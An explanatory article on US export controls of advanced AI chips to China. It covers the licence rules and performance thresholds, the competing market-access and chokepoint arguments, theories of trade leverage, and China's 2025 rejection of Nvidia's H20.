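# Should the United States sell advanced AI chips to China? The case for market access and the case that chips are a strategic chokepoint

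## AI chips and the US export rules before July 2025

Since October 2022 the United States has limited the sale to China of advanced AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. Nvidia, an American company, makes most of the leading ones. The government tightened the limits in 2023 and again in April 2025, then began to loosen them. Nvidia, some officials and some analysts want American firms to be free to sell in China again, because they think a ban hands the market to Huawei, China's main maker of rival chips, and pushes Chinese developers off American software. Their critics reply that China cannot make enough of these chips itself, so each sale gives up an advantage the United States would otherwise keep. The dispute was still unresolved on December 3, 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, faced questions in the Senate about chips smuggled into China, according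 to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

### What an AI chip does

To run an AI model, a chip multiplies two numbers, adds a third, and repeats this hundreds of trillions of times a second. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), which Nvidia first sold for computer games, does thousands at once. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto used Nvidia's GPUs to create AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what was in a photo, and Nvidia then shifted its investment towards AI.

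In training, chips adjust billions of a model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output is good enough. Inference runs the finished model to answer queries or carry out tasks. According to the Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank analysis that warns against large sales, training is usually limited by how fast chips do arithmetic, while inference is more often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory.

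A rough calculation shows why memory speed matters so much. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights takes up 70 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read every weight from memory and do about 140 billion operations. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, reads 4 terabytes a second and performs 296 trillion operations a second, so the reading takes 17.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic about half a millisecond. Nvidia's H200 needs 14.6 milliseconds for the same reading. For a single user, the H200 is therefore only about a fifth faster, even though it does arithmetic nearly seven times as fast.

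The gap opens up once many users share the chip, because one pass through the weights then serves all of them while the arithmetic multiplies. At about 40 simultaneous users the H20's arithmetic takes as long as its reading. The H200 gets to about 200. (This ignores the memory that each user's conversation takes up, which in practice is a lot.)

AI chips keep their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory stacked in layers and packaged with the processor. Comparing two of Nvidia's chips comes close to isolating the effect of this memory. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists the H200 with the same arithmetic speed as the older H100, but 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth. Nvidia reports that the H200 runs Llama 2 70B, a model of the size in the example above, 1.9 times as fast. Part of that gain comes from the larger memory capacity, since Nvidia ran 32 requests at a time on the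 H200 and only 8 on the H100.

No single chip can train a leading model, so developers connect thousands of them. According to the Institute for Progress, xAI's Colossus fleet had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 newer chips in June 2025. The chips must constantly exchange intermediate results, and slow links leave them idle. An H200 exchanges data with its neighbours at 900 gigabytes a second, but normally only within a group of eight. On one demanding inference task, Nvidia found that the chips did 3.5 times less useful work when the group grew to up to 64 over poorer links. Compute, the total processing capacity available for AI work, therefore depends on how many chips a developer has, how good each one is and how well they connect.

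### Who makes them

Nvidia and its American rival AMD design chips, which TSMC manufactures in Taiwan. Three firms (SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, Micron in the United States) make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which has to go into the same package as the processor. TSMC's most advanced processes rely on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon and are built only by the Dutch company ASML. Huawei designs its own AI chips, the Ascend series, and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes them. Export controls keep ASML's most advanced machines out of China, so SMIC uses older equipment and processes, and Huawei's output remains small beside Nvidia's. ABC News reports that manufacturing capacity, packaging and memory have all lagged behind demand.

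### How an export licence works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and issues the licences. A seller looks up the product on the BIS control list, where each entry gives technical limits and the destinations they apply to. If the chip meets the limits and the buyer is in one of those destinations, the seller has to apply for a licence, and BIS reviews the application with other agencies. The rules can also apply to chips made in Taiwan, because under the foreign direct product rule BIS claims authority over certain goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software.

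The decision then depends heavily on the review policy for that product. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh each sale without a presumed answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present controls, applied a presumption of denial to most applications to sell to China. It applied case-by-case review to chipmaking items bound for factories in China that belonged to American or certain allied companies, with officials considering factors such as the level of the technology, the factory's customers and its compliance plans.

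The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and less powerful chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on conditions that protect supply to American customers and require independent testing. The agency can still refuse any application, but it expected to receive about 100 more a year because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the default.

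### The rule of October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified the first rule by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones, to speed up military decisions, and to monitor its citizens. Beijing also works to remove the barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, which makes it hard for a seller to know where a product will end up. So the rule covered a whole class of chips sent to anyone in China, whereas earlier controls had mostly depended on the seller knowing of a forbidden user or use. The same rule restricted chipmaking equipment.

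A chip needed a licence if it reached two thresholds. The first was a processing score of 4,800, calculated from the chip's speed and the length of the numbers it processed. The second was a data transfer rate with other chips, which ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide, puts at 600 gigabytes a second.

The rules restricted a chip only if it met both thresholds, so slowing its links was enough to keep it legal to export. Nvidia sold China the A800 and later the H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower links. Guru3D's *NVIDIA introduces new product line for China adhering to US export regulations* gives the A800's link speed as 400 gigabytes a second.

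### October 2023 and total processing performance

A year later BIS had concluded that chips outside the 2022 limits could train AI models almost as well as those inside them. Its new rule dropped the link-speed test, as the National Law Review notes, and with it went the loophole that had let the A800 and H800 through. What remained was a cleaned-up version of the processing score. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) names it total processing performance, or TPP, and defines it like this:

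TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The formula doubles it because the industry counts each step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the manufacturer's datasheet. Bit length is the size of the input numbers. Chips typically run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying by bit length typically gives both the same score. For example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both score 4,800. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

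Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* reproduces a then-unofficial slide that lists the H20's speed as 296 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision and 148 trillion at 16-bit precision. The Institute for Progress uses the same 8-bit figure.

H20: 296 × 8 = 2,368 (and 148 × 16 = 2,368)

Nvidia's page for the H200 lists 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits, but that figure is for processing that skips zeros in the data. BIS counts only "dense" processing, which doesn't skip them, and SemiAnalysis gives the dense figure as 1,979 trillion.

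H200: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Anyone who took the headline number would get 31,664, twice the right answer.

The 2023 rule also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimetres of the chip's advanced logic silicon. BIS wanted to stop buyers from getting round the TPP limit by using more, smaller chips. For example, a chip with a TPP of 6,000 and 800 square millimetres of this silicon has a density of 7.5. If it were split into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of only 2,000, under the 4,800 limit, but its density would still be 7.5.

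The strictest tier covered data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. Applications to sell these chips to China faced a presumption of denial. A lower tier covered data-centre chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A seller could ship a lower-tier chip to China without a licence if it notified BIS first and the government did not object within 25 days. Chips for gaming and other uses outside data centres were exempt from these controls if their TPP was below 4,800.

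BIS also extended the licence requirement to many more countries, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, because Chinese companies had been buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and using data centres abroad. In a comment to BIS, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap American firms left. BIS replied that it shared the concern about an uneven playing field and meant to keep the controls as focused as possible.

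Nvidia again designed chips to fit within the limits. The H20 scores 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. It also had to keep its density below 3.2, which at that score requires a very large chip, with more than 740 square millimetres of silicon. Tom's Hardware also lists two smaller chips. The L2 scores 1,544, just below the lowest threshold of 1,600, and the L20 scores 1,912, a level at which whether the rules apply depends on density. None of these limits covered memory bandwidth, and the H20 had plenty of it. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024*, Nvidia planned volume production from the second quarter of 2024.

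### Five chips compared

The table compares the H20 and H200 with three other chips that come up repeatedly in the dispute. The B300 is the flagship of Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H200's. The B30A is a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia was reportedly planning for China, and the Ascend 910C was Huawei's best chip in late 2025. The figures for these three come directly or indirectly from the Institute for Progress. The B300's are one-eighth of the institute's figures for an eight-chip server, and the B30A's are half the B300's. The 910C's are calculated from the institute's estimate that the H200 has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the 910C.

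| Chip | Processing at 8 bits (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Release | Sales to China under the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4.0 | 2024 | Within the limits for case-by-case review |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4.8 | 2024 | Case-by-case review |
| B30A | about 2,250 | about 27,000 | about 4 | Not released by December 2025 | Presumption of denial; the administration had decided against exports in November 2025 |
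| B300 | 4,500 | 54,000 | 8.0 | 2025 | Presumption of denial |
| Ascend 910C | about 1,500 | about 12,000 | about 3.2 | On the market by 2025 | Chinese product, not a US export |

The limits behind the last column are a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 terabytes a second.

TPP somewhat overstates the performance of Blackwell chips because it counts their ability to calculate with 4-bit numbers. The B300 runs three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 bits, which raises its score from 36,000 to 54,000. The Institute for Progress found that AI companies were hardly using that extra speed for training in late 2025, so it prefers to compare chips at 8 bits. On that basis, the H200 is 6.7 times as fast as the H20, although the Institute's own summary says "almost 6x", which does not match its figures. But the H20 has 83% of the H200's memory bandwidth, which made it a good inference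 chip for its price.

### The H20 licence requirement of April 2025

Through 2024 Nvidia could sell the H20 in China without a licence. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that showed that Chinese AI was much further along than many people had thought, and American technology shares fell. In April the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence too, although its TPP was still under the published thresholds. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025), a commentary that favours sales, presents this as a response to DeepSeek. Nvidia told investors that the requirement would last "for the indefinite future", and Brookings puts the resulting charge against the company's earnings at more than $5 billion. In July, after Huang met President Trump, Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licences.

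## What each side assumes about chips, trade and leverage

In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration defended selling Nvidia's H20 to China with two arguments that are hard to reconcile. ChinaTalk's podcast episode *EMERGENCY POD* played a clip of President Trump calling the H20 "an old chip that China already has". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", according to Rhodium Group's research note *Back to the Future*. But if China already has an equally good chip, buying Nvidia's won't make it dependent.

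An advocate of sales can reconcile the two claims by saying that Chinese hardware has nearly caught up but Chinese software has not. The two arguments still rest on different assumptions, so a reply to one may not answer the other.

### The market-access case

The case for selling is a chain of four claims:

1. China has chips that can stand in for American ones, or soon will, so a ban denies it little.
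2. Sales to China help pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead.
3. Customers that American firms turn away will go to Huawei, which will use the money and experience to improve its chips and eventually export them.
4. Developers who build on an American platform tend to stay on it, and this gives the United States influence.

Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, summed up the goal as "Winning the AI race = market share". David Sacks, another of Trump's advisers, warned that China was already exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to poorer countries. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) quotes both men but argues that Huawei was not yet exporting AI chips because it could not meet demand at home.

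Nvidia's share of the Chinese market can fall without its rivals selling more chips. Huang has said that the share fell from 95% to 50% after the controls, but Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, objected that the whole market had shrunk. Suppose Nvidia sells 95 chips and its rivals sell 5. If the government then cuts Nvidia's sales to 5, its share drops to 50%, even though its rivals still sell only 5.

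*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that found no harm to innovation across thirty firms. But Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China in 2024, so the finding is weak evidence about the effect of losing most of that market.

The claims about substitutes, revenue and rivals would apply equally to tractors or aircraft. Together they form a simple version of the case for market access, which is that if China can replace the product anyway, American firms may as well have the money and the customers. Critics who accuse the government of treating chips as an ordinary product are mainly attacking this version.

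Supporters of the platform claim also think chips are strategic, because a country that has built its AI industry on them would suffer if it lost them. In this stronger version of the argument, selling chips gives the seller leverage by making the buyer dependent.

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, applies similar reasoning to Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips. He argues that China is less likely to attack an island whose chips it relies on. Schneider doubts this and guesses that chips would rank about twelfth among the things a Chinese leader would weigh before a war. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, pointed out on the same episode that TSMC can still make nearly everything except AI chips for Chinese companies. A ban on AI chips would therefore leave much of China's dependence on Taiwan in place.

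### The chokepoint case

The opposing chain also has four claims:

1. For some years China will be unable to make or buy close substitutes in the numbers it needs.
2. Most American chips sold there will therefore add to China's compute instead of replacing Chinese chips.
3. More compute means better AI and wider use of it, including by China's military and intelligence services.
4. The United States gains more from controlling the supply than from the revenue.

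Heim thinks the debate pays too much attention to the quality of Chinese chips and too little to their quantity. Estimates of Huawei's 2025 output ranged from 200,000 chips (US officials) to 805,000 (AI Frontiers' article), while Heim put American output at about 10 million. New Chinese chip designers would not necessarily close that gap. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) makes the general point that a second designer does little for a country's security of supply if it uses the same factory and memory supplier as the first.

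The claim that sales add to China's compute depends on displacement, the extent to which an imported chip replaces a Chinese one that would otherwise have been made. For chips of equal quality:

compute added = chips sold × (1 − displacement)

If displacement is 0, selling China a million chips adds a million to its total. If it is 1, the sale adds none, because those chips only replace ones Huawei would have sold. In the short run displacement should be low, because Huawei already sells every chip it can make and a competitor's sales don't reduce its output. In the long run it could be higher, because losing customers leaves Huawei with less money and less feedback from users. But that assumes Huawei needs those customers, and Beijing can replace them with subsidies and government orders.

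Senator Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, told Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang in December 2026 that the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott also said that profit would never come before patriotism.

### The foreign availability test

The argument over substitutes is much older than AI chips. According to the National Academies, American officials recognised after the Second World War that their export controls would fail if other countries freely sold the same goods, and in 1949 the United States and its allies set up a committee, CoCom, to run a joint embargo. The Congressional Research Service's *Export Administration Act of 1979 Reauthorization* describes later debates between people who wanted looser controls to promote exports and people who feared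 that this would harm national security.

Current law partly supports both sides. U.S. Code's *Statement of policy* (2018) allows controls on items that would add significantly to a hostile country's military potential, but only after the government fully considers the effect on the American economy. The Code also states that controls the United States imposes alone are generally less effective when the item is widely available abroad.

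The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* turns this idea into a test for national security controls. An item meets the test if the buyer's country can actually get an alternative of comparable quality from outside US jurisdiction, in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective. Alternatives made in the buyer's own country count.

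A company can request an assessment after BIS refuses it a licence. If the Secretary of Commerce finds foreign availability, the department normally grants the licence or lifts the control. The President can keep the control on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to end the availability, which is an odd requirement when the supplier is China itself. The procedure is also outdated in other ways. In June 2026, its list of "controlled countries" still included China alongside Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which are now NATO allies.

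How the quality condition applies to the H20 depends on whether the control is meant to limit training or inference. Huawei's Ascend 910C has about five times the H20's TPP but only 80% of its memory bandwidth, so it is the better chip for training but arguably the worse one for inference. The rules allow for this because the comparison covers any attribute relevant to the control's purpose.

Under the quantity condition, a sufficient quantity for a country like China is one that meets its *military* needs, so Huawei's low output weakens the market-access case less than it might seem to. The Chinese army could in principle take what it needed from Huawei and leave the country's internet companies short. Supporters of controls would answer that the army also benefits from what those companies do with their chips, which is close to BIS's reasoning in 2022.

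Rhodium Group distinguishes two ways of setting the limit. A freeze-in-place control, its name for the Biden administration's approach, keeps the permitted performance fixed or lowers it while American chips improve. A sliding-scale control raises the limit as Chinese chips get better, so that Nvidia always has something competitive to sell. The sliding scale follows naturally from the foreign availability test, but it gives Beijing a second reason to support Huawei, because every advance Huawei makes improves China's own supply and also pushes Washington to allow a better American chip.

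### Trade as a source of power

The idea that sales can create leverage dates back to at least 1945, when Hirschman's *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* set out how a state can use foreign trade to gain power over others, and compared the theory with Nazi Germany's trading methods. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains Hirschman's central point as being that two countries can both benefit from trade, but unequally, and that this inequality gives one of them power over the other.

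Hirschman also used an index to measure how heavily countries relied on a few trading partners. In its modern form, the index adds up the squares of each partner's share of trade. A country that buys everything from one supplier scores 1, and one that buys equally from ten scores 0.1.

Selling advanced AI chips to China makes China stronger, but it also gives the United States leverage, because it can threaten to stop future sales. The chokepoint case gives more weight to China's added strength, while the stronger version of the market-access case gives more weight to US leverage.

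Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, study networks rather than pairs of countries. Businesses tend to route money, information and goods through a few central hubs because it is cheaper and everyone else already uses them. A government with legal authority over a hub, and the domestic institutions to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange transfers. The United States could only watch internet traffic, because it lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage.

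AI chips only partly fit this theory. Farrell and Newman distinguish the power of controlling hubs from a simpler kind of dependence, in which one country relies on another for a product it can't get elsewhere. They also doubt that their theory applies to commodities with many suppliers and no shared infrastructure. Advanced chips are different, because few companies can make them and production runs through hubs such as TSMC, over which the United States claims authority under the foreign direct product rule. But a finished chip is not a hub, because once it is running in a Chinese data centre, officials in Washington can't normally see what it is doing or turn it off.

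### Why the target builds its own

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, put the contest into a mathematical model. A dominant country, the hegemon, makes a demand and threatens to withhold something if its target refuses. In simplified notation, let V(in) be what the target's economy is worth to it with access to the hegemon's goods, V(out) what it is worth without them, and c the cost of the demand. The target gives in if

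V(in) − c ≥ V(out)

The most the hegemon can extract is therefore V(in) − V(out), the difference between what the other country gets with access and what it gets without it. This gap is the hegemon's power, and it can widen the gap by making access more valuable or the alternatives worse. In the model, for example, it can subsidise exports so that foreigners come to rely on them. By this logic, Lutnick's plan to get Chinese developers "addicted" is rational.

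A target that expects the hegemon to use its leverage can reduce that leverage in advance. Suppose the target's economy is worth 100 with access and 60 without. The hegemon can extract 40 by threatening a cut-off, which leaves the target with 60. If the target builds up its own industry beforehand, its economy becomes less efficient and is worth only 90 with access, but it would be worth 80 after a cut-off. The hegemon can then extract only 10, so the target keeps 80, which is 20 more than if it had not prepared.

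In the basic version of the model, which is about payment systems, every country follows this logic until it has cut itself off from the hegemon completely. All of them end up worse off than if nobody had used coercion or prepared for it. Clayton and colleagues also find that a hegemon can gain power by credibly limiting its demands, because other countries then have less reason to leave.

Both sides of the chip dispute face the problem that their policy can encourage China to build its own chips. Refusing to sell gives China a reason to do so, and so does selling with the announced aim of making China dependent. A credible American promise not to exploit that dependence would help, but the more complete the promise, the less leverage the United States would keep.

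Clayton and colleagues have some evidence that firms react in this way. They used AI language models to analyse company earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had responded to the semiconductor controls by doing more research and development at home. This shows that the firms made an effort, but not how many good chips they produced as a result. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports another model, by Yoon and colleagues, in which overly strict controls speed up the rival's innovation and overly lax ones make evasion easy.

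Another result concerns how quickly power disappears. Clayton and colleagues find that a hegemon with 95% of the supply of some input is much more powerful than one with 85%. The standard formula for production with substitutable inputs shows why. If a supplier with share s disappears, the buyer's cost rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(1 / (ε − 1))

where ε measures how easily the buyer can switch between suppliers. With ε = 5, a number chosen only for illustration, losing a supplier with 95% of the market raises costs by 111%. At 85% the rise is 61%, and at 75% it is 41%. The first ten points of lost share weaken the threat by far more than the next ten.

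If the buyer can get more from the remaining suppliers at the same price, as the formula assumes, even a small Chinese industry could take away much of America's leverage. That would support the market-access case. But Huawei can't supply more at the same price while its factories and memory supply are at their limits, so supporters of controls can accept the formula and still say that it doesn't describe China yet.

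### Owned chips and rented chips

How much a threatened cut-off would hurt also depends on whether the buyer owns or rents its chips. Suppose a company needs 100,000 chips, each of which lasts five years. If it owns them and bought them in equal batches over the past five years, a complete cut-off would leave it with 80,000 after one year, 60,000 after two and none after five. If it rents them from American data centres, it would lose them all on the first day.

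The difference grows once the company can get some chips at home. Suppose domestic factories supply 20,000 equally good chips a year, a fifth of what the company uses. If it owns its chips, it can replace every one that wears out, so it never loses capacity and a cutoff is no longer a threat. If it rents them, a cutoff leaves it with only 20,000 chips after one year, and it needs five years to recover.

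The chips in real fleets aren't spread so evenly by age. If the company had doubled its purchases every year, only about 3% of its chips would wear out in the first year of a cut-off. But it would still lose all its planned growth, which could matter more in a field where its competitors keep expanding.

Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* compares chips with electric generators. The seller of a generator has no say in what the buyer runs on it, whereas a power company can keep controlling its customers' supply. AI Frontiers adds that the owner of a data centre can check who its customers are and detect forbidden uses. In Farrell and Newman's terms, a rented data centre is a hub where the United States could monitor users and cut them off, but it has little chance to do either once a chip is sold. China can see this too, so it has the most reason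 to avoid the arrangement that gives Washington the most leverage.

### Does the chokepoint case answer both versions?

Scarcity is a strong reply to the simple version of the argument that a ban gives the Chinese market to Huawei. If Huawei can't fill the orders that Nvidia turns down, most of those customers will go without, and no one takes over the market for now. This reply depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and estimates of its 2025 output differ by a factor of four.

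Scarcity doesn't refute the stronger version of the argument, though. If anything, it supports it, since a scarce product is a good one to make a rival depend on. Critics have several other arguments, including one from AI Frontiers that selling chips doesn't lead customers to use American AI models, since 100 of 103 Chinese models had been trained on American hardware. In 5G telephone networks, by contrast, a country that buys Huawei's equipment also has to use its software.

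That is good evidence against the hope that chip sales will spread American models. It is weaker evidence against leverage, which only requires that losing the chips would hurt. If nearly every Chinese model was trained on American chips, Chinese developers depended on them. The generator comparison is also weaker evidence against leverage, because a manufacturer still has some leverage over a customer who needs new generators every year.

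The stronger claim, that dependence gives the United States leverage, is harder to defend, because a buyer that already owns its chips feels a cut-off slowly and can use the delay to build replacements. Just Security expects Beijing to keep funding its own chip industry whatever the United States sells. Heim says Chinese cloud companies are already hedging by buying Huawei's chips alongside Nvidia's, because they don't know when Washington will cut them off again. Sales may therefore create dependence for a while but give the United States little leverage.

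The chokepoint case has a difficulty because "leverage" covers two aims, limiting China's capabilities and changing its behaviour. The first requires a government to withhold chips, while the second requires it to have something it can still take away or offer to restore. The same chip can't fully serve both aims, and people who defend controls as "leverage" don't always say which one they mean.

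Much of the remaining disagreement is about what China would find hardest to replace. The market-access side assumes it is Nvidia's software and the habits of its users, while the chokepoint side assumes it is the number of good chips.

### What both sides accept, and where they differ

Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, said on ChinaTalk that both sides want the United States to lead in AI but disagree about how. They also agree that controls encourage China to become self-sufficient. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a study of how governments could use chips to regulate AI, says that restricting China's access strengthens its incentive to build a supply chain without the United States.

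The two sides disagree less about chipmaking equipment than about chips. Rhodium Group expected the Trump administration to keep export controls on the equipment even while it allowed H20 sales, since a company competing with Huawei has good reason to want Huawei's factories held back.

| Assumption | Market-access case | Chokepoint case |
|---|---|---|
| What the product is | A platform that has to compete for customers | A scarce input for civilian and military AI |
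| What counts as winning | Having the most customers and developers | Having a lead in compute and AI capability |
| Substitutability | Chinese hardware is good enough or soon will be; the software is harder to replace | China can design good chips but can't make enough of them |
| Time horizon | The long run, in which lost customers help a rival grow | The next few years, while China is still short of chips |
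| Displacement | High: American sales take business from Huawei | Low: Huawei sells all it can make, so imports add to the total |
| Beijing's response | It will let companies buy the better product, and bans are what push it towards self-reliance | It will pursue self-reliance anyway and use imports to fill the gap |

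## The H20 in 2025: can sales keep Chinese developers on American software?

In July 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, hoping that Chinese developers who kept using Nvidia's chips would stay on American software. But Beijing urged companies to avoid the chip, and by early 2026 Nvidia had earned only about $60 million under the new licences, according to its *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations*. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the roughly ten weeks before the government began requiring licences in April 2025.

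The plan to keep Chinese developers on American software by selling the H20 failed before its effect on developers was clear. Evidence on whether software can keep developers in place has to come from elsewhere, mostly from labs that have tried to switch away from Nvidia.

### From the April letter to the 15% share

The government imposed the licence requirement on April 9 through an "is informed" letter, which binds the company that receives it without changing the published rules. Nvidia (2025) said in a securities filing that month that the letter covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. The letter thus covered fast memory, which the 2023 rule had not restricted. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

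In the same filing, Nvidia forecast a charge of up to about $5.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to its May results (Nvidia, 2025), so Brookings' figure of more than $5 billion appears to be the forecast.

Nvidia announced on July 14 that it would get its licences, and officials explained the decision on CNBC the next day. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the United States should stay one step ahead of what China can build "so they keep buying our chips" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). He described the H20 as only America's "fourth best". David Sacks called it a "deprecated chip" and wanted to take market share from Huawei without selling China the best American products (Lowe, 2025, *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says*). Officials also claimed that the April ban had always been a bargaining chip, which Rhodium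 Group says they had not done before, and Lutnick linked its removal to Chinese rare-earth magnets.

Lutnick and Sacks described a chip good enough to take sales from Huawei but too weak to help China much. The H20 fits the second part of that description poorly because it is weak only at training. Rhodium Group objects that the administration treated inference as irrelevant, even though China's plans to spread AI through its factories and services depend on large amounts of it.

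In August the administration added the condition that Nvidia and AMD give the government 15% of the proceeds from selling certain AI chips to approved Chinese buyers, Fortune (2025) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented the arrangement as a model for other companies with sensitive technology to sell. But Gordon (2025) reports in *Nvidia still isn't sure if it can sell chips to China* that the government did not turn the arrangement into a regulation that summer, and that Nvidia warned shareholders such a demand could lead to lawsuits.

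Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, thought that up to $5 billion of H20s could ship in the next quarter if relations improved, which would have brought the government $750 million at 15%. The same share of the $60 million that Nvidia eventually earned is $9 million. The payment had nothing to do with either official argument for selling. It doesn't make a chip less useful to the Chinese army, and if Nvidia had passed it on to buyers, Huawei's chips would have become slightly more attractive.

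### Beijing tells companies not to buy

On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor" risks in the H20. The regulator was concerned that someone could track the chips or switch them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any such feature. The official Xinhua report, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking technology in exported chips. The lawmakers wanted to catch smugglers, but their proposal also gave Beijing a respectable reason to distrust the chips that the United States did want to sell.

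By August 12, Chinese authorities had spent several weeks sending companies notices discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government or national security work, according to Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). A longer version of the story in Advisor Perspectives (2025) adds that the notices were not an outright ban. Fudzilla reports that the internet regulator then informally told large platforms, including ByteDance and Alibaba, to freeze their purchases.

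In September the regulator went further, telling companies to stop testing another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D, and to cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The chip is made for workstations but can also run AI, and several companies had been planning to buy tens of thousands. In November Kress said that large orders for the H20 had never materialised. TrendForce reports that she attributed this to geopolitical tension and growing competition.

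### Did Lutnick's remark cause the refusal?

Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*, citing the Financial Times, reports that some of China's leaders found the remark "insulting" and that regulators then looked for ways to move companies off the H20. Talk of getting Chinese people addicted to a foreign product recalls the Opium Wars, in which Britain forced China to accept the drug trade.

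But self-reliance was already Chinese policy. Rhodium Group says the push for it accelerated with the American export controls of October 2022. In 2024 China's planning agency introduced energy-efficiency rules that technically barred data centres from installing H20s, and regulators were also investigating Nvidia under competition law. Tom's Hardware reports that the government had told data centres to buy at least half their chips from domestic makers. A source close to the regulators told the Financial Times that Lutnick had given them "one more reason" to push Chinese chips, which suggests they were already doing so.

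Existing policy doesn't fully explain the refusal either. Those energy rules already existed when Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in early 2025, so Beijing could have blocked the chip then and chose not to. Besides Lutnick's remark, two things changed that year. Washington showed in April that it could cut off supply overnight, which led Chinese companies to step up testing of chips from Huawei and Cambricon, another Chinese designer. American lawmakers were also openly discussing how to track exported chips. The remark probably affected the timing and tone of the refusal more than the decision itself. It is hard to attribute to one television interview either the September order, which concerned another chip, or Beijing's reluctance in 2026 to let in the much better H200.

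In September, Reuters reported that large Chinese technology companies still wanted Nvidia's chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia CEO Huang caught between US Chinas larger agendas*. The customers behaved as Lutnick expected, but their government overruled them. Rhodium Group had identified this weakness in July, when it listed among the administration's assumptions that Beijing would not intervene and that Nvidia's better technology would outweigh its customers' political reasons to leave.

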